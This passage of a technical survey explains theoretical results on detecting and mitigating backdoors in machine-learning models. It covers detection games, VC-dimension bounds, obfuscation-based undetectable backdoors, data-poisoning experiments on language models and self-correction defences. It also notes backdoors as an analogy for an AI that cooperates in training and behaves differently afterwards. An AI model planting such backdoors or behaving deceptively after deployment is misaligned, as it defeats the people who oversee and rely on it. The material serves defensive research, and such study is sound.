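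An attacker who knows σ can defeat smoothing with a larger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way, in which the attacker picks an input and corrupts the model's answers everywhere around it. Smoothing then gives the same wrong answer throughout that neighbourhood.

The attacker loses almost no accuracy by doing this. In a space with 100 dimensions, halving a ball's radius leaves 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of its volume, so a test on random inputs would in practice never land in the corrupted part. SCALE-UP and TeCo also query altered copies of the suspect input, so an attacker could exploit them in the same way.

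### A game in which chance picks the trigger

Christiano and colleagues use a game to study when a defender can flag a triggered input. The players use a fixed class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves. In this game, a trigger is a whole input rather than a pattern that the attacker adds to one.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
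2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender gets f with an ordinary random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function and draw more random inputs labelled by the function. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. Guessing wins half the time, so a defence is useful only if it does better.

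The attacker is not allowed to choose the trigger, because the defender would then have no way to tell the original function from the backdoored one. Christiano and colleagues give an example with functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger x* before choosing the original function f, they could let f answer 1 only on x* and let the backdoored function f* answer 1 only on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. In both cases the defender would receive a function with one random special point, together with an unrelated input on which it answers 0, so no detector could do better than guess.

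#### How flexible the functions are

The defender's chances depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible combination of labels. For example, the rules "answer 1 if x is at least t, and 0 otherwise", with one rule for each number t, have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points, no rule can label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

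Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". A defender does well if the backdoor changes far fewer than one in VC inputs. The detector that achieves this works by voting:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. Predict the label of the suspect input from these examples alone.
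3. Repeat with fresh examples, and flag the input if most predictions disagree with the function's own answer.

If ε is one in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 examples, and the chance that they include any point the attacker changed is at most 20%. If they include none, they are the same examples the original function would have produced, so the prediction usually matches the original answer. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the constants in the proof give a total failure rate of at most about 1.5%.

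The vote also needs a random trigger. The predictor makes few mistakes on average, but an attacker who could choose the trigger would choose an input that the predictor gets wrong.

No detector can do much better than this one. If a class can produce every combination of labels on some set of inputs, flipping one label gives another normal member of the class, so the defender can't infer anything about the changed label from the others.

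#### Defending quickly

The predictor in this theorem's proof takes exponential time, which is too slow for a practical defender. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class with an efficient learning algorithm has an efficient defence, provided ε is small enough.

For decision trees, defence can even be faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its answer at a leaf. If inputs are random strings of bits, only one in 2³⁰ reaches a given leaf that is 30 tests deep. A backdoor that changes the tree's answer on very few inputs must therefore be at a deep leaf, so the defender can check how deep the suspect input goes.

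Suppose the original and backdoored trees have at most 1,000 leaves each and differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The trigger must then reach a leaf at least 30 questions deep in at least one of the trees. Fewer than one in a million random inputs get that deep in the original tree, so a trigger almost always reaches a deep leaf in the backdoored tree. The defender evaluates the backdoored tree once and needs no other examples.

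A similar check is harder for other kinds of model. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor that changes its answer on just one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. A defender who checked single gates for unusual signals would therefore find none when the trigger arrived. The defender could expose the backdoor by rewriting the formula, but would have to find the right equivalent form.

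#### Where obfuscation defeats the defender

For general circuits, which can carry out any efficient computation, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing. They assume that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, as in the proofs about hidden backdoors.

The attacker starts by obfuscating a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. To add the backdoor at the input x*, the attacker "punctures" the key there. The punctured key still computes every other output but reveals nothing about the output at x*. The attacker then writes the wrong output for x* into the program and obfuscates the result.

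The defender fails because it can't tell the original program from the backdoored one. The proof compares both with a third program, which has the punctured key and the correct answer for x* written in. This third program behaves like the original on every input, so obfuscation hides which of the two the defender has. It differs from the backdoored program only in the written-in bit, and without the full key that bit looks random whether it is right or wrong.

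A function with random-looking answers is very different from an image classifier. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit, but one might still exist for a narrower class that includes useful classifiers. Christiano and colleagues leave the question open even for shallow circuits, in which the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input size.

### Attackers who can only label training data

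The attacker in the obfuscation proof writes the function directly, but many real attackers can only add examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker can't plant a trigger rule that is easy to install but too hard for a defender to learn.

If a model can learn the rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

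Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker used a secret rule to decide which lists were triggers. The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied the 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512.

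With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. For the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples, but the backdoor did not work on new ones.

Kaneko assumes that the defender can read the weights and has many inputs already labelled as triggered or clean, but a runtime defender usually has no triggered inputs before the first attack. Kaneko also tried a tool that searches a model for likely triggers and used the results to build the defender's training set. This worked well when the trigger was a single string or two strings that had to appear together. With ten strings, most runs missed the accuracy target even with 10,000 examples.

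The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training. Signature-based backdoors therefore remain possible.

### Getting the answer from other inputs

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* describes a defence that only needs to query the model and never tries to decide whether an input carries a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method, random self-reduction, comes from 1980s work on programs that correct their own errors. It replaces a question about one input with questions about random inputs.

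Suppose the correct answer to an input x is 7x modulo 100, which means the remainder when 7x is divided by 100. This function is linear, so for any number u,

f(x) = f(u) + f(x − u)

with all sums taken modulo 100. An attacker has changed the model's answer for x = 30 from 10 to 99. The defender doesn't ask about 30. Instead, the defender draws a random u, say 81, and computes 30 − 81 = −51, which is 49 modulo 100. The model answers 67 for 81 and 43 for 49. These add up to 110, which is 10 modulo 100, so the defender has recovered the correct answer.

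Because u is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so is x − u, whatever x is, even if the attacker chose it. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each query has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, so the sum is wrong at most 2% of the time. In the example, the sum is wrong only when u is 30 or 0, because one of the two queries is then 30.

The defender can repeat this 15 times with fresh random numbers and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least eight of the 15 estimates are wrong, which happens at most about once in 7 billion times.

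The defence works whether the trigger is fixed, input-aware or protected by a digital signature, because it almost never runs the model on the suspect input, so the trigger has almost no chance to activate the backdoor. The attacker could succeed only by corrupting far more inputs, and the defender would notice that when testing the model's accuracy.

With one number as input, the defender could work out directly that the multiplier is 7. The method saves effort when the input has n numbers, each with its own unknown multiplier. Learning all the multipliers takes about n examples, while 15 estimates take 30 queries regardless of n.

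#### Inputs that are not whole numbers

Modular arithmetic wraps around, so x − u is always a valid input. With real numbers, x − u may fall outside the range the model was built for, and its distribution depends on x, so an attacker could predict where the queries would fall.

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by choosing two points on a straight line through the suspect input. They pick the distances so that each point, taken alone, is a uniformly random input. A linear function changes at a steady rate along any line, so the defender can use the two answers to calculate the value at the suspect input. If the points lie at distances r and r′ and the model answers y and y′, the estimate is

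(1 − λ)y + λy′, where λ = r / (r − r′)

The defender repeats this and takes the median.

For example, suppose the correct values are 2.98 at distance 0.99 from the suspect input and 2.92 at distance 0.96. The function rises by 2 per unit of distance, so its value at the suspect input is 2.98 − 2 × 0.99 = 1. If the model returns 2.99 instead of 2.98, the estimate drops to 0.68. The error grows from 0.01 to 0.32 because the two points are close together and far from the suspect input.

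This gets worse as dimensions increase, since almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. Under the theorem, errors can grow by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of dimensions. A small colour image has 3,072 values, so to get within 1 of the right answer, the model would need to be accurate to about 0.000016 on 99% of inputs. With some trusted labelled samples and harmless noise in the true labels, a refined version reduces the growth to roughly n to the power of 0.9. It also stops the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

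The method extends to polynomials, whose terms can multiply input values together. For a polynomial of degree k in n input values, the defender needs k + 1 points on the line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ. For degree 2 and 3,072 input values, that factor is about 150 million.

Much of this growth is unavoidable. On a unit ball, the function that is 0 everywhere and the function 1 minus the squared distance from the centre differ by 1 at the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, they differ by less than 0.02 on all but about one point in a trillion, so we may learn almost nothing about the centre from a model that is almost perfect on random inputs.

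#### Cleaning the whole model

These methods perform local mitigation, which produces a clean answer for one input at a time. Global mitigation produces a clean model, which the defender can use without going back to the suspect one.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a global method for inputs made up of n values that are each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of those values. The majority of three values, for instance, is

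½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A function is Fourier-heavy if each weight is either zero or at least some threshold τ in size. Here τ is ½. Functions that depend on only a few inputs are Fourier-heavy, and so are shallow decision trees.

The method has two steps:

1. Query the suspect model to find which products have large weights, using a known procedure called the Goldreich–Levin algorithm.
2. Estimate those weights again from trusted labelled samples.

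The defender uses only the suspect model's list of products to build the clean model. A backdoor that affects few inputs can shift each weight only slightly, so it can't add a product to the list or remove one. The defender therefore gets almost exactly the same distribution of clean models whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

This works for the majority example if the suspect model is wrong on at most about 0.17% of inputs. More complicated functions have smaller weights and need a more accurate model. For a decision tree with up to 10 questions and about 1,000 possible inputs to ask about, the guarantee requires an error rate below about one in 36 million.

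#### Why it can't work for every kind of data

A defender with enough trusted samples could always discard the suspect model and train a new one, so mitigation is useful only if it takes fewer resources than retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no single method can do this for every data distribution.

Their simplest example is a function whose label for each input is an independent coin flip. The answers to other inputs then give the defender no information about the correct label for the suspect one. However often the defender queries the model, each answer is no more useful than another labelled sample. Self-correction works only when the correct answers to different inputs are related.

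The defender also has to know the relation. Goldwasser and colleagues treat this as their only security assumption, because a defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of random samples rather than assume it.

### Who picks the trigger and who picks the data

The two 2024 papers give the attacker almost opposite powers.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
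|---|---|---|
| Who picks the data and the correct function | The attacker | Nature |
| Who picks the input under attack | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender can see | The whole model | Answers to queries |
| Trusted labelled samples | None | None for the basic linear and polynomial methods, some for the others |
| Noise in the correct labels | Not allowed | Allowed |
| What the defender produces | A decision to accept or reject the input | A clean answer or a clean model |

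Goldwasser and colleagues' assumptions about what the attacker and defender can do are more realistic for road signs. An attacker can choose which sign to put a sticker on but can't choose what road signs look like. Their defender also has no more access than a customer who rents a model. But they need the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical rule, whereas Christiano and colleagues cover any class of functions that isn't too flexible.

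The two guarantees also differ slightly. Christiano and colleagues' defender must determine whether the model's answer on a given input differs from the original function's. Goldwasser and colleagues require only an answer that is accurate on average and that the attacker can't influence much. That answer could still be wrong for the suspect input, but only in the way an honestly trained model's answer might be.

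Christiano and colleagues treat backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate during training and behave differently afterwards. They note that the analogy is imperfect because nothing in that case forces the trigger to be random. A defence that relies on retraining might also reproduce the behaviour it was meant to remove.

### What is missing for images and text

Self-correction needs queries that together determine the answer to the suspect input. Each query must also look like an ordinary input that the defender picked without seeing the suspect one. For a linear function, the queries u and x − u meet both conditions, where x is the suspect input and u is chosen at random. Nobody has found an equivalent for photographs. Subtracting a random picture of a truck from a picture of a stop sign gives a jumble of colours, and adding the model's labels for the truck and the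 jumble doesn't give "stop".

STRIP also blends the suspect image with random ones, but every blend contains part of the suspect image, so a trigger can survive. The blends don't look like ordinary photographs, so an attacker can train the model to treat them differently. Purifiers produce more natural pictures, but these also depend on the suspect image.

A defender could avoid this problem by generating a completely new picture with the same correct label, but would have to know that label already and so would not need the suspect model.

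The linear and polynomial methods also do arithmetic with the model's answers, so a defender who receives only class labels, such as "stop" or "yield", can't use either method. The Fourier method can use labels, but it assumes that every combination of input values is equally likely. For images, almost all such combinations look like static. A classifier that is excellent on photographs can still give meaningless answers on static, so the defender couldn't rely on those answers.

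Text has the same problems. No known method can use the labels of other, randomly chosen film reviews to work out whether a given review is positive. Deleting or replacing a few words leaves most of the suspect text in the query.

Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broad classes of real-world data have the structure that self-correction needs. They also suggest that access to the model's weights, or knowledge of its architecture, might allow other forms of self-correction.
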